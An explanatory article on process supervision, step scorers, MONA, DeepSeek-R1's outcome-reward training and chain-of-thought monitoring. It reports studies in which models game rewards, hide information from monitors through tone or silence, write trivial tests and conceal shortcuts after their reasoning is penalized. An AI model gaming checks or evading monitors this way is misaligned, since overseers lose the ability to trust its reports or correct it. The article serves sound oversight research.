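SCOPE can check its steps because people defined every legal step in advance. Most reasoning has no such list, so someone has to judge whether a step is good, or train a model on people's judgments. Process supervision uses those judgments as feedback. Its early advocates wanted it for safety as much as for better answers.

### The case for judging steps

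Stuhlmüller and Byun's research lab, Ought, was working on AI for reviewing scientific literature. In *The spectrum* (2022), they contrast two reasons for trusting a system: it has produced good results before, or people understand what each part does and why the parts should work together. Astronomers relied on the second reason when they expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work, since no earlier copy had flown.

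The safety argument for process supervision starts from the difficulty of specifying long-term goals. Nobody can write a formula for avoiding every side effect that people would dislike if they understood it, so developers reward something measurable that only roughly matches what they want. A capable enough system may eventually find it easier to corrupt the measurement than to do the work. If the reward depends on people's judgment of each step and not on the result, the system gains nothing by faking the result. Judging steps also suits tasks whose results arrive too late to train on, such as forecasts decades ahead.

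Stuhlmüller and Byun were not sure process supervision would prevail. Training a whole system on one measure nearly always improves its score on that measure, but the system's parts gradually lose their separate meanings. Systems trained this way had already overtaken more structured ones in computer vision and language. The argument also has a gap, because a system that can't gain by faking results may still gain by fooling whoever judges the steps.

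### Right answers with wrong steps

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) is the first comprehensive comparison of the two kinds of feedback on a language task. The team used a model with 70 billion parameters and GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. They measured *final-answer error* (the share of problems with a wrong answer) and *trace error* (the share of correctly answered problems in which human raters found a wrong step). Trace errors matter more to an overseer because checking the answer doesn't catch them.

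In one problem, Tyrion goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time, and the task is to find how many masks he uses in two days. A model trained on final answers correctly worked out six masks a day. It then wrote that Tyrion "goes out 6 face masks every day" and that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied six by two and got the correct answer, 12. The researchers picked this example because it was bad, but it shows that a model can be rewarded for a correct answer even when its reasoning contains errors.

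The model wrote 96 solutions to each problem, and the system chose one by majority vote or with a separate scorer. An *outcome scorer* was trained on final answers, and a *step scorer* was trained on people's judgments of individual steps.

| Training of the model | Choice among solutions | Final-answer error | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded for right answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
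| Imitated human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Rewarded for right answers | Outcome scorer | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitated human solutions | Outcome scorer | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitated human solutions | Step scorer | 14.1% | 3.5% |

With majority voting, the two training methods gave almost the same final-answer error, but the model trained on answers made many more trace errors. The size of that gap is uncertain because the raters often disagreed. That model's trace error rate of 19.8 percent would be 7.9 percent if both raters had to find a mistake and 31.7 percent if one was enough.

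Surprisingly, the outcome scorer's judgments matched people's step labels 85 percent of the time but its own training labels only 77 percent. Uesato and colleagues suspect that the scorer could recognize a correct step more easily than it could work out the final answer. When they rewarded the answer-trained model based on the scorer's judgments instead of on whether its final answer was right, its trace error fell from 12.4 to 5.5 percent.

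They warn that this may not carry over to other subjects. In math, a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer, so outcome feedback indirectly teaches good steps. But an assistant may raise its satisfaction ratings by manipulating its users.

### How people labeled PRM800K

OpenAI tried a harder test, with a stronger model and far more human feedback. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, had GPT-4 write solutions to problems from MATH, a set of competition-style questions. Labelers then read each solution one step at a time and gave each step one of three labels:

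| Label | Instruction to the labelers |
|---|---|
| Positive | Correct, reasonable, easy to verify, and makes progress toward the solution |
| Neutral | Correct, reasonable and easy to verify, but makes no progress |
| Negative | Anything else |

In one problem, the model must find the numerator of a fraction equal to 2/5 whose denominator is 7 less than 3 times the numerator. The model calls the numerator *x* and writes 5*x* = 2(3*x* − 7), then 5*x* = 6*x* − 14, and gets *x* = 14. Each equation makes progress toward the answer. If the model had written 5*x* = 6*x* − 7, a labeler should have marked that step negative.

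The labelers saw the correct final answer but no reference solution, so they wouldn't favor one method. For nearly all of the data, they stopped at the first step they rated negative. The training set has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

The researchers mostly showed labelers solutions that the current step scorer had rated highly but that had wrong answers, because labeling obvious mistakes would have done little to improve the scorer. They retrained the scorer between rounds. In this phase, 13.2 percent of the solutions reached the correct answer, although 74.1 percent of the labeled steps were correct.

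To test the finished scorer, GPT-4 wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems. The scorer picked one per problem, and its choice had the right answer 78.2 percent of the time. An outcome scorer did only slightly better than a majority vote, and the step scorer's lead grew as the number of solutions increased. The researchers also tried recent American school exams and math competitions, with 100 solutions per problem:

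| Test | Problems | Majority vote | Outcome scorer | Step scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 86.7% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 71.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 82.2% | 77.8% | 86.7% |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 32.8% | 49.1% | 53.2% |
| All | 234 | 61.3% | 63.8% | 72.9% |

The two scorers had been trained on different solutions, so the comparison didn't isolate the effect of the type of feedback. A follow-up used the large step scorer in place of human labelers to generate both step and outcome feedback on the same solutions for training smaller models. The models trained on step feedback did better at every dataset size. The experiment also found that a small amount of step feedback works about as well as a large amount of outcome feedback, which may explain why Uesato and colleagues saw little difference in final answers.

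Lightman and colleagues argue that process supervision is "inherently safer" because it rewards reasoning that people endorse instead of using results as a stand-in for good behavior. They also say it has a "negative alignment tax", meaning the safer method performed better. But they never trained GPT-4 on the step scores, so the experiment doesn't show what such training does to a model's reasoning. They graded the chosen solutions by their final answers and didn't count invalid steps. The trace errors that Uesato and colleagues measured are more direct evidence that process supervision improves reasoning.

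### From step scores to one number

The step scorer gives each step a probability of being acceptable. Lightman and colleagues multiply these to estimate the probability that the whole solution is correct. An alternative is to take the lowest score. Here are three invented solutions of ten steps each:

| Step scores | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Ten at 0.99 | 0.904 | 0.99 |
| Nine at 0.99, one at 0.30 | 0.274 | 0.30 |
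| Ten at 0.88 | 0.279 | 0.88 |

The last two have nearly the same product, but an overseer should treat them differently, because one has a single suspicious step to examine and the other has mild doubt throughout. The product also falls as solutions get longer, so forty steps at 0.99 each give only 0.669. In the tests with 1,860 solutions, the product and the minimum performed almost equally well (78.2 and 77.6 percent). Someone reviewing a single decision should still ask for the score of each step.

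### Whose judgment the score contains

A step's score, such as 0.30, combines several people's value judgments with a model's prediction of those judgments. The instructions set the standard, and they count a correct step as negative if it is hard to verify, which favors reasoning that people can follow. Uesato and colleagues instead counted a step as a major mistake if it was incorrect or if the model would have to undo it to reach the solution. A correct step that is hard to check could therefore be acceptable under their rule but negative under OpenAI's.

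The labelers had to decide what "reasonable" or "progress" meant for a particular line of algebra. Before starting the main phase, they had to agree with the researchers on at least 75 percent of 30 test questions, and OpenAI later removed those whose work fell too far in quality. The researchers' sense of a good step therefore helped determine whose labels were used.

Finally, the scorer has to apply these judgments to steps that no labeler has seen, and it gives no reasons. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have five balls of different colors. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, and Bob then moves a random ball back. The question is how likely the bags are to end up with the same contents. GPT-4 mistakenly counted five ways out of 30, one for each color, and the scorer accepted this. After Alice's move, Bob has two balls of the color she moved and can return either, so there are ten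 ways and the probability is 1/3, not 1/6.

An auditor can read the public labels to see how people judged similar steps, which isn't possible with KataGo's value function. But the labels don't show how the scorer computed a particular score.

### Labels without human judges

Human labels are expensive. Peiyi Wang, Lei Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced them with a procedure inspired by Monte Carlo tree search. A language model starts from a given step and writes *N* continuations to the end of the problem. A program then compares their answers with the known correct one and gives the step one of two kinds of label:

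- hard label: 1 if at least one continuation reaches the right answer, and 0 if none does
- soft label: the number of continuations that reach the right answer, divided by *N*

If three of eight continuations succeed, the hard label is 1 and the soft label is 0.375.

These labels worked well as training data. Rewarding Mistral-7B, a small language model, with a scorer trained on hard labels raised its accuracy on GSM8K from 77.9 to 84.1 percent, while an outcome scorer raised it to 81.8 percent. On MATH, the automatic labels also produced a better scorer than PRM800K did. Peiyi Wang and colleagues attribute this to their dataset's larger size and to PRM800K's solutions coming from GPT-4 rather than from the kind of model being scored.

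But the labels now measure how useful a step is to the model that continues from it, instead of recording a human's judgment of whether the step is valid. Tyrion's solution has already reached 12 by the end of the sentence about two days in a day, so nearly every continuation would give the right answer and the step would get a high label. A valid step could get a zero if the problem is too hard for the model.

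The researchers also labeled 160 steps by hand. With four continuations per step, the hard labels matched theirs 86 percent of the time. Agreement fell with more continuations because of false positives. If each continuation has a 10 percent chance of recovering from an invalid step, the step has a 34 percent chance of being labeled good with four continuations, 57 percent with eight, and nearly 100 percent with 64. Running more continuations can therefore make the hard label a worse guide to validity. The soft label doesn't have this problem, but it still measures only the chance of success.

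### When outcome data are enough

If results can generate step labels, perhaps developers don't need separate feedback on steps. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that, under certain conditions, learning from results requires only moderately more data. Their method takes solutions that each have one total reward *R* and finds the step rewards whose sums best match those totals:

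minimize Σ (*r*(step 1) + … + *r*(step *H*) − *R*)²

The outer sum runs over all the solutions. A learning method that needs step rewards can then use the estimates. With high probability, the error in predicting how well a new policy will do is at most a constant times

*H*^(3/2) · √(*C* · log(*K*/*δ*) / *n*)

Here *H* is the number of steps, *n* is the number of scored solutions, *K* is the number of candidate reward functions and *δ* is the allowed chance that the bound fails. *C* measures how well the data cover the new policy's steps. If the new policy takes a step in 10 percent of its solutions and that step appears in 1 percent of the old solutions, *C* is at least 10. Quadrupling the data halves the bound, while doubling the number of steps requires eight times as much data for the same bound.

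The result rests on these assumptions:

- The total reward is the sum of the true step rewards.
- The true reward function is among the candidates.
- The data include every step the new policy might take, in the same situation, often enough to keep *C* small.

The third condition requires the data to cover only individual steps in their situations. Earlier analyses often required coverage of whole solutions, which can take exponentially more data. Jia and colleagues conclude that any advantage of process supervision in experiments probably comes from the learning algorithms, not from a basic shortage of information in the results.

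The first assumption matters most for oversight. The theorem treats step rewards as parts of the total, so both kinds of feedback are based on the same standard, and the theorem is only about how efficiently a system can learn it. If the total rewards only a right answer, it includes no penalty for saying that there are two days in a day, even if a person would judge that step wrong. No amount of data will recover the missing penalty.

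Jia and colleagues also show that the choice of automatic label matters. A *Q-function* gives the expected total reward after a step, much like the soft label above. An *advantage function* gives how much the step improves on the policy's average expected reward at that point. They prove that the advantage function of any policy can serve as an optimal step reward, whereas a Q-function can lead to worse policies.

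One reason may be that adding up Q-values rewards padding. Suppose a first step raises the chance of a right answer from 0.5 to 0.9, and two empty remarks follow. If training adds up Q-values, each of the three steps gets a reward of 0.9, for a total of 2.7. If it uses advantages instead, the rewards are 0.4, 0 and 0, so the empty remarks add nothing.

### MONA: approving a step without rewarding its results

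Step feedback alone doesn't remove the incentive to game results. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a step gets credit for its own reward and for the rewards that follow. A model can therefore learn a step that looks fine to the judge but makes a later reward easier to fake. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval", removes the credit for later rewards. According to *Thoughts on process-based supervision*, MONA is a newer name for the idea that Stuhlmüller and Byun promoted, which others trace mainly to the researcher Paul Christiano.

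For an action *a* in a situation *s*, the two training objectives are:

- ordinary reinforcement learning: maximize *r*(*s*,*a*) + expected later rewards
- MONA: maximize *r*ᴵ(*s*,*a*) + *r*ᴬ(*s*,*a*)

*r*ᴵ is the immediate reward, and *r*ᴬ is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the action will help later. The overseer thinks ahead, but training never uses the outcome of the model's plan. The model can still learn long plans, provided that each step makes sense to the overseer.

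The Google DeepMind team built three test environments. In the first, a version of Gemini 1.5 Flash writes tests for a programming task and then writes code that must pass them. A judge checks whether the tests are correct but not whether they cover the whole task. With ordinary training, the model wrote correct but trivial tests and code that passed them but failed better, held-out tests. With the same feedback, training with MONA led to lower measured reward but better code.

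The second environment is more worrying for anyone who reads a model's text. The model summarizes a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality and then decides from the summary alone. By design, the right decision matches the applicant's cash flow 70 percent of the time and their nationality 100 percent of the time. A monitor reads everything the model writes and penalizes any mention of nationality.

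With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through tone. In one example, a Welsh applicant earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. The model's summary described this as "a very low debt-to-income ratio", but for an otherwise identical English applicant it warned of "very little disposable income". The monitor penalized almost nothing, but changing only the nationality in the applications greatly reduced the model's score, so its decisions depended on nationality. Under MONA, the same change barely affected the score, and the model did about as well as it could without using nationality.

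In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality, but the model still left nationality out and conveyed it through tone, so this hidden code was not simply a response to the monitor.

The third environment is a small grid in which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it detects a box going in. With ordinary training, the agent blocks the camera with one box so that it can score with both. With MONA, it pushes in a single box as intended.

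MONA's main drawback is that a model can't learn a good plan that its overseer doesn't recognize as good. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that looked like a blunder but proved brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA would be unlikely to teach such a move. They consider MONA unnecessary for the systems of early 2025 and propose it mainly for much more capable ones.

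MONA also does not prevent tricks that fit within one step. In the coding task, the model could still write a program that recognizes each test and returns the expected answer. The steps must therefore be small enough for an overseer to evaluate.

Approval must not depend on results either. In one version of the loan task, the researchers based approval on the decision a frozen copy of the model made from the summary, and the model began conveying nationality again. This rules out automatic step labels based on continuations, like those in *Math-Shepherd*. They may be good training data for math, but using them in MONA would bring back the incentive it is meant to remove.

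### Steps that please the judge

Even with MONA, training rewards a model for writing steps that look good to the judge. When an attentive person judges every step, a trick within one step is plausibly easier to catch than one spread over many. But developers usually train against a learned scorer, and recent experiments on such scorers are discouraging.

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on problems from a hard math competition, with step scores as its only reward. With a scorer from Skywork, the reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, but accuracy peaked at 3 to 4 percent. With a scorer from Qwen, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The language model had learned to write only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

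The scorer correctly found no mistake in that sentence. The sentence would probably be labeled neutral under the PRM800K instructions, and Lightman and colleagues counted neutral steps as acceptable in their main results. The failure is partly due to the standard, which requires each step to be free of errors but does not require the steps together to solve the problem.

The model trained with Skywork's scorer instead wrote elaborate but faulty solutions. To find out why its scores had risen, Tiwari and colleagues reworded its solutions to new problems without changing the math. The average score had risen from 0.246 to 0.641 during training, and rewording lowered it to 0.472, so 43 percent of the gain came from style. The rest of the gain remained after rewording but brought little improvement in accuracy.

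These tests were severe, because the model was small, the problems were far too hard for it and right answers earned no reward. But the problem also appears under easier conditions. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), a larger model trained with a conventional step scorer also came to give trivial answers. A scorer trained on new labels for the PRM800K solutions prevented this, but the model then put its whole solution into one long step. That defeats much of the purpose of process supervision, because the overseer no longer has separate steps to judge.

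Scorers can also be unreliable when nobody is training against them. *EST-PRM* (2026) tested five public scorers on 4,687 chains of reasoning, making changes that did not affect the correctness labels. Some scorers were most sensitive to the position of steps, and others to extra steps. A scorer that was more accurate on ordinary solutions could be less robust to these changes.

*A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) rates outcome scorers as harder to game than step scorers, because outcome scorers are tied to answers that a program can check, while step scorers may reward wordy, empty steps. This weakens the claim that process supervision is inherently safer, at least in math. It doesn't refute Stuhlmüller and Byun, who were most concerned about tasks whose results can't be reliably checked. DeepSeek gave the risk of gaming as one reason for not using step scorers to train R1.

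Tiwari and colleagues recommend checking final answers as well as steps, which would catch the one-line reply. But if the reward for the answer also counts toward earlier steps, the incentive behind the loan summaries returns. Developers can avoid this by keeping MONA's separation between steps, or by using step scores only to choose among finished solutions. In the OpenAI experiment, the step scorer still chose well among 1,860 solutions per problem, but GPT-4 had not been trained to get high scores from it.

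*Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (2026) points out that standard evaluations don't test how a scorer behaves when someone optimizes text against its score. An overseer who relies on step scores should therefore ask whether developers used the same scorer in training. If they did, the model was trained to get high scores from it, so a high score is weak evidence that the model's reasoning is sound.

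## DeepSeek-R1 and outcome reward: what training on answers does to the text

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a language model that writes a long chain of thought before it answers. Its developers first built a version called R1-Zero, which learned to reason almost entirely from rewards for right answers, with nobody scoring the steps. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025) describes the training. Newer models have overtaken R1, but researchers still use its training method, or close variants, to study how outcome rewards affect the text that an overseer reads.

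### From a question to an update

R1-Zero started as DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion parameters that had only learned to predict text. Developers usually have a model imitate worked solutions next. DeepSeek skipped that stage because it suspected that human solutions would limit what the model tried. Training then repeated four steps:

1. The model gets a question whose answer a program can check, and writes 16 answers to it. A template asks for the reasoning first and the final answer after it, each inside its own markers.
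2. A program gives each answer a reward of 1 if the final result is right and 0 if it is wrong. For coding questions, it runs the code on test cases. A separate reward, with equal weight, is for using the markers correctly.
3. The program compares each answer with the others in its group and calculates its *advantage*.
4. An update to the model's weights makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Two safeguards limit how far the model can move in one update and how far it can drift from an earlier copy of itself.

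The method is called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), and its central formula is short:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Take a group of eight answers, two of them correct, and suppose that all eight use the markers properly, so that the format reward cancels out. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about −0.58. The numbers change with the difficulty of the question:

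| Correct answers out of eight | Advantage of a correct answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

A rare success therefore counts heavily, and a question that the model always gets right or always gets wrong teaches it nothing.

Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, regardless of its content. If one of the two correct answers contained the claim from the face-mask problem that "there are 2 days in a day", the update would reinforce that claim as much as the multiplication that followed. The update would also discourage a sound first step in a wrong answer, along with the mistake that made the answer wrong.

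Some of this averages out. If a remark appears in one correct answer and three wrong ones, its pushes add up to 1.73 − 3 × 0.58, which is roughly zero, because answers with the remark are correct exactly as often as the group as a whole. If it appears in both correct answers and three wrong ones, the total is about +1.7, and the model will write it more often. This is a simplification, since the same words can have different effects in different answers. But broadly, the reward selects for text that tends to come before right answers, whether or not the text is true or describes how the model reached its answer.

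### More checking, more "wait"

On AIME 2024, a high school mathematics competition, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent over training. Its answers also became much longer. Guo and colleagues counted ten words that suggest reflection, such as "mistake", "verify" and "wrong", and found that their frequency rose five- to sevenfold. The word "wait" was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after step 8,000. In one algebra problem, an intermediate version wrote, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here", and started over.

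No part of the reward was for checking. Presumably, responses that included it were right more often, so the updates made it more common. The habit also had some basis in the model's original training text, which contained a lot of mathematics and code, as well as some web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models.

An overseer should be careful with words like "Wait". The word may mark a point where the model reconsidered, or it may be a phrase that training strengthened because it often appeared in successful answers. The overseer can't tell which from the reward, and needs experiments on individual steps to find out whether a written second thought changed anything.

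### An explicit standard and unwritten estimates

The standard in this training is easy to find because it is in the answer checker. The checker compares final answers with reference answers in mathematics, looks at the chosen option in science questions, and uses hidden tests for code. Someone could audit all of this without reading any chains of thought, and would also learn what the standard leaves out. For example, DeepSeek excluded mathematical proofs because a program could not easily judge them.

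The estimates are much harder to find. A model working on a problem has to decide whether to continue with an approach or try another, and R1 seems to do this with some skill. On a set of competition problems from 2024, it wrote fewer than 7,000 tokens of reasoning for the simple ones and more than 18,000 for the hardest. Something in the model must respond to how well a solution is going. KataGo's log would record this estimate as a number, and Tree of Thoughts would record it as a label. In R1's text, it may appear as a remark that the algebra is getting messy, or it may not appear at all. The possibility that it is missing matters more as newer models do more of their reasoning without text.

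GRPO doesn't supply an estimate either. An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization, trains a second network to predict the final reward from an unfinished answer. GRPO replaces that network with the group's average. Guo and colleagues wanted to save memory, since the second network is usually about as large as the model. They also argue that the final reward is very hard to predict partway through a long chain of thought, because the model may later revise or contradict what it has written. An overseer who reads only the first half of a trace has the same difficulty.

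### Why DeepSeek gave up step scores and tree search

DeepSeek had tried both of the more structured approaches. Guo and colleagues give three reasons for dropping process reward models:

- It is hard to define what counts as one step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to tell whether a step is correct. Automatic labels may not be good enough, and human labels don't scale.
- A model trained against a learned scorer will find ways to exploit it, and retraining the scorer costs computing power and complicates the process.

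They still consider such scorers useful for ranking finished answers or guiding a search. Their third reason also applies to rewards that don't score individual steps. When DeepSeek trained with a learned model of helpfulness, the reward kept rising while performance on programming problems fell. The company therefore used rewards based on human preferences only in the last 400 of the 1,700 training steps in R1's final stage.

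The experiment with Monte Carlo tree search followed AlphaZero's recipe. DeepSeek prompted the model to mark the steps of its reasoning, searched over those steps with the help of a value model, and trained both models on the answers the search found. DeepSeek planned to repeat this cycle, with each round improving the next, but ran into two problems. A chess position has a few dozen legal moves, but the number of possible continuations of a text grows exponentially with its length. DeepSeek capped how far the search could extend each node, which sometimes left the search stuck on mediocre solutions. The value model was also hard to train, and since it guided every step, the cycle didn't keep improving.

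Guo and colleagues don't rule out these methods. *DeepSearch* (2025) later put tree search back into outcome-reward training. Each node in its tree is a 256-token piece of text, and a total budget of 16,384 tokens limits the tree's depth to about 64 nodes. With longer pieces, the tree had fewer branches and the search was less likely to find a correct solution. But a 256-token piece can stop mid-thought, so these nodes are less convenient for a human reader than the short equations in Tree of Thoughts.

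DeepSeek's choice had a clear disadvantage for oversight, because R1 leaves only the text and the final result. A step scorer or a search tree would have left a judgment on each part of the reasoning, even if an unreliable one.

### Making the text readable

R1-Zero's text was also hard to read. It sometimes switched between Chinese and English within a single chain of thought. The base model had learned mostly from those two languages, and an answer earned the same reward whether it was written in Chinese, English or a mix of the two.

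To fix this in R1, DeepSeek added a *language-consistency reward*, which is the share of words in the chain of thought that belong to the target language. A trace with 900 of its 1,000 words in the right language earns 0.9. DeepSeek tested the effect of this reward on a smaller model with 7 billion parameters. Without it, the model mixed languages more and more as training went on. With it, the language stayed consistent, accuracy in mathematics was about the same, and accuracy in coding fell slightly. That is a good tradeoff for an overseer, although the reward improves only legibility.

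DeepSeek also changed the style of the reasoning. It collected correct, readable traces from R1-Zero, had people rewrite some of them more conversationally, and used a language model to rewrite more in the same style, which people then checked. DeepSeek trained R1 on several thousand of these examples before starting its reinforcement learning. R1-Zero had tended to write "we" or avoid pronouns, whereas R1 more often writes "I". DeepSeek wanted to make the product pleasant to use, and Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the style may lead users to trust the model more than they should. They say that the lively reasoning mainly reflects DeepSeek's design choices and is not a sign of humanlike intelligence.

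Right after the restyling stage, accuracy on AIME was 59.0 percent, compared with 77.9 percent for R1-Zero. Guo and colleagues attribute the lower score to the small number of examples. Later training raised it to 79.8 percent.

So outcome rewards were not the only influence on R1's text. Its developers also shaped it directly in at least three ways, through the language reward, the rewritten examples, and a safety scorer that could lower the reward for unsafe content in either the reasoning or the final answer. The helpfulness scorer evaluated only the final summary, because DeepSeek wanted to interfere with the reasoning as little as possible.

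### Tests with planted hints

If the reward depends only on the answer, training doesn't directly encourage a model to write down everything that influenced it. Researchers can test for omissions by planting an influence. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favors a certain option. When a model switched to the hinted option, the hint had very probably caused the change, so the researchers checked whether the chain of thought acknowledged it. On average across six kinds of hints, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25 percent of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 percent.

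Those rates describe models from early 2025. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) added hints to difficult science questions and kept the cases in which the answer changed. Four language models judged whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence. It did in 89.4 percent of cases for Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, and in 54.3 percent for a 14-billion-parameter model trained to imitate R1's output. The rate varies a great deal between models, but the higher figures don't prove that models have become more open, because the earlier tests used different hints and judges.

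Hint tests can also make a monitor look better than it is. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Yan and Hewitt, 2026) points out that the monitor can see the hint in the prompt and may succeed just by spotting the same words in the reasoning. A bad habit learned in training leaves no such clue in the prompt.

### When ordinary training helps the monitor

Several groups had noticed that traces become easier to monitor early in outcome-reward training, even though the reward does not target this. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, tested how far the effect extends. They trained Qwen3-4B and a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 on mathematics, code, science, instruction following, or mixtures of these, and rewarded only correctness and format.

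The main measure multiplies how often a monitor flags the cases it should flag by how often it clears the cases it should clear. A monitor that flags 80 percent of the bad cases and clears 90 percent of the good ones scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores 0. Most of the test cases used planted hints.

| Training data | Largest gain in the first 300 steps | Further change by step 800 |
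|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | +0.17 | +0.03 |
| All four subjects | +0.15 | +0.09 |
| All except instruction following | +0.12 | +0.05 |
| Code | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Mathematics | +0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | +0.06 | 0.00 |

These figures are averages over both models. The early ones are the best results within the first 300 steps, so random variation will have inflated them somewhat. The differences between subjects are more informative. Training on science barely helped on average, and it made Qwen3-4B's traces harder to monitor on code questions.

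Instruction-following data, for which a program checks whether a reply obeys explicit constraints, helped most consistently. It also helped when the researchers trained the models on the other three subjects first and then for 600 more steps on instruction following. The best score rose from 0.54 to 0.64 for Qwen3-4B and from 0.42 to 0.57 for the distilled model, although these versions also had more training in total.

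Better reasoning didn't reliably bring better monitorability, and for some combinations of model and subject the two moved in opposite directions. The distilled model's average score was 0.21 after training on hard mathematics problems, compared with 0.39 after training on easy ones. Xiong and colleagues suspect that the model got too few of the hard problems right to develop consistent patterns of reasoning. Raising the limit on answer length during training from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens also lowered the score, from 0.36 to 0.29.

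In transformers, attention measures how much one part of a text draws on another. As monitorability rose, both the reasoning and the answer drew more on the prompt, while the answer drew less on the reasoning. This suggests that monitoring did not improve because the models relied more on what they wrote. Xiong and colleagues warn of a "false sense of monitorability", in which the trace mentions the hint because it stays close to the prompt, not because the answer depends on the trace. To check for this, they changed the conclusion at the end of the reasoning and tested whether the answer followed. Qwen3-4B checkpoints that did well on the hint tests mostly did well here too, which is reassuring, but the match was less consistent for the smaller model.

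### When the reward and the instructions disagree

In those experiments, the reward matched what the prompt asked for. Yan and Hewitt studied what happens when it doesn't. Their base models were gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b from OpenAI and Nemotron 3 Nano from Nvidia. For each task, they trained one copy with a reward that matched the instructions and another with a reward that contradicted them.

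| Task | What the prompt asks for | What the wrong reward favors |
|---|---|---|
| Length | A reply within a word limit | A reply that exceeds the limit |
| Judging | Fair scores for two replies that people liked equally | A high score for the reply from Google's Gemini |
| Coding | A correct program | A program that passes some tests but fails others |

The copies trained on the wrong reward did what it favored in 87 percent of cases on average, compared with 5 percent for the other copies. A monitor, GPT-5.6 Luna, read the prompt and the chain of thought, but not the output, and tried to tell whether the model was pursuing the stated task. It flagged only 18 percent of the outputs that broke the instructions.

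The monitor failed because the reasoning often didn't show what the model would do. In the length task, the reasoning was mostly about how to stay within the limit, yet some replies ran to three times the limit. In some of the coding runs, the reasoning shrank to phrases like "Output code". A more capable monitor helped a little when the reasoning contained a draft of the program to check. It didn't help in the judging task, where the reasoning rarely mentioned which company's model had written a reply.

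The result doesn't depend on the reward contradicting the prompt. When Yan and Hewitt removed that conflict by deleting the word limit from the prompt, the average monitoring score stayed about the same. One model became easier to monitor because it listed all the topics it would cover, and a long list suggests a long reply.

These rewards were wrong far more often than a developer's would usually be, so 18 percent is not an estimate for commercial systems. But the result helps explain the one from Xiong and colleagues. In both studies, the reasoning seems to stay close to the prompt, so it is a good guide to the model's behavior only when the prompt and the reward agree. An overseer would therefore want to know how reliable the reward was before deciding how much to trust the traces.

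### Penalizing what the model writes

The most direct way to get rid of bad reasoning is to penalize it. Google did this by accident in a training run described in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), when it applied a shortcut penalty to a model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61 percent, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

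This is the danger that Davies and Bearman warn about. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, had already seen it at OpenAI when they deliberately penalized such reasoning. The model kept cheating but hid its intent. Penalizing the reasoning can teach a model to stop mentioning a shortcut, but it does little to discourage the shortcut itself if that still earns a reward. Anyone who read only the traces from Google's run would have seen a large improvement. Google cites the episode as an example of why it does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

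The same caution applies to the safety scorer that evaluated R1's reasoning. If unsafe text becomes rarer under such a scorer, the model may have become safer, but the text alone isn't enough to show this, because the scorer judged that same text. Evidence from the model's behavior would be more convincing.

### Training that makes the reasoning more informative

Training can accidentally make traces less informative, so perhaps it can also be designed to make them more informative. In 2026, three groups tried this without penalizing any particular content.

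Jia, Benton and Easley kept the same reward but changed how the model learns from it. They start from the idea that information from the prompt should reach the answer through the reasoning rather than bypass it. In their most consistent method, called CoT Gradient, the model still reads the prompt and writes the answer as usual, but only the positions in the chain of thought contribute directly to the weight update, so most of the learning goes into the reasoning.

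In one experiment, a small Gemma model from Google did arithmetic with a hint that was right 75 percent of the time. With ordinary training, it increasingly followed wrong hints and seldom mentioned them. CoT Gradient made it mention them much more often and raised its accuracy when the hint was wrong. In another experiment, a larger Gemma model repaired faulty programs and could cheat by writing a table of the expected test results. It learned to cheat under every method. After ordinary training, its reasoning almost never revealed the table, but with CoT Gradient, it usually revealed the table more often as cheating became more common.

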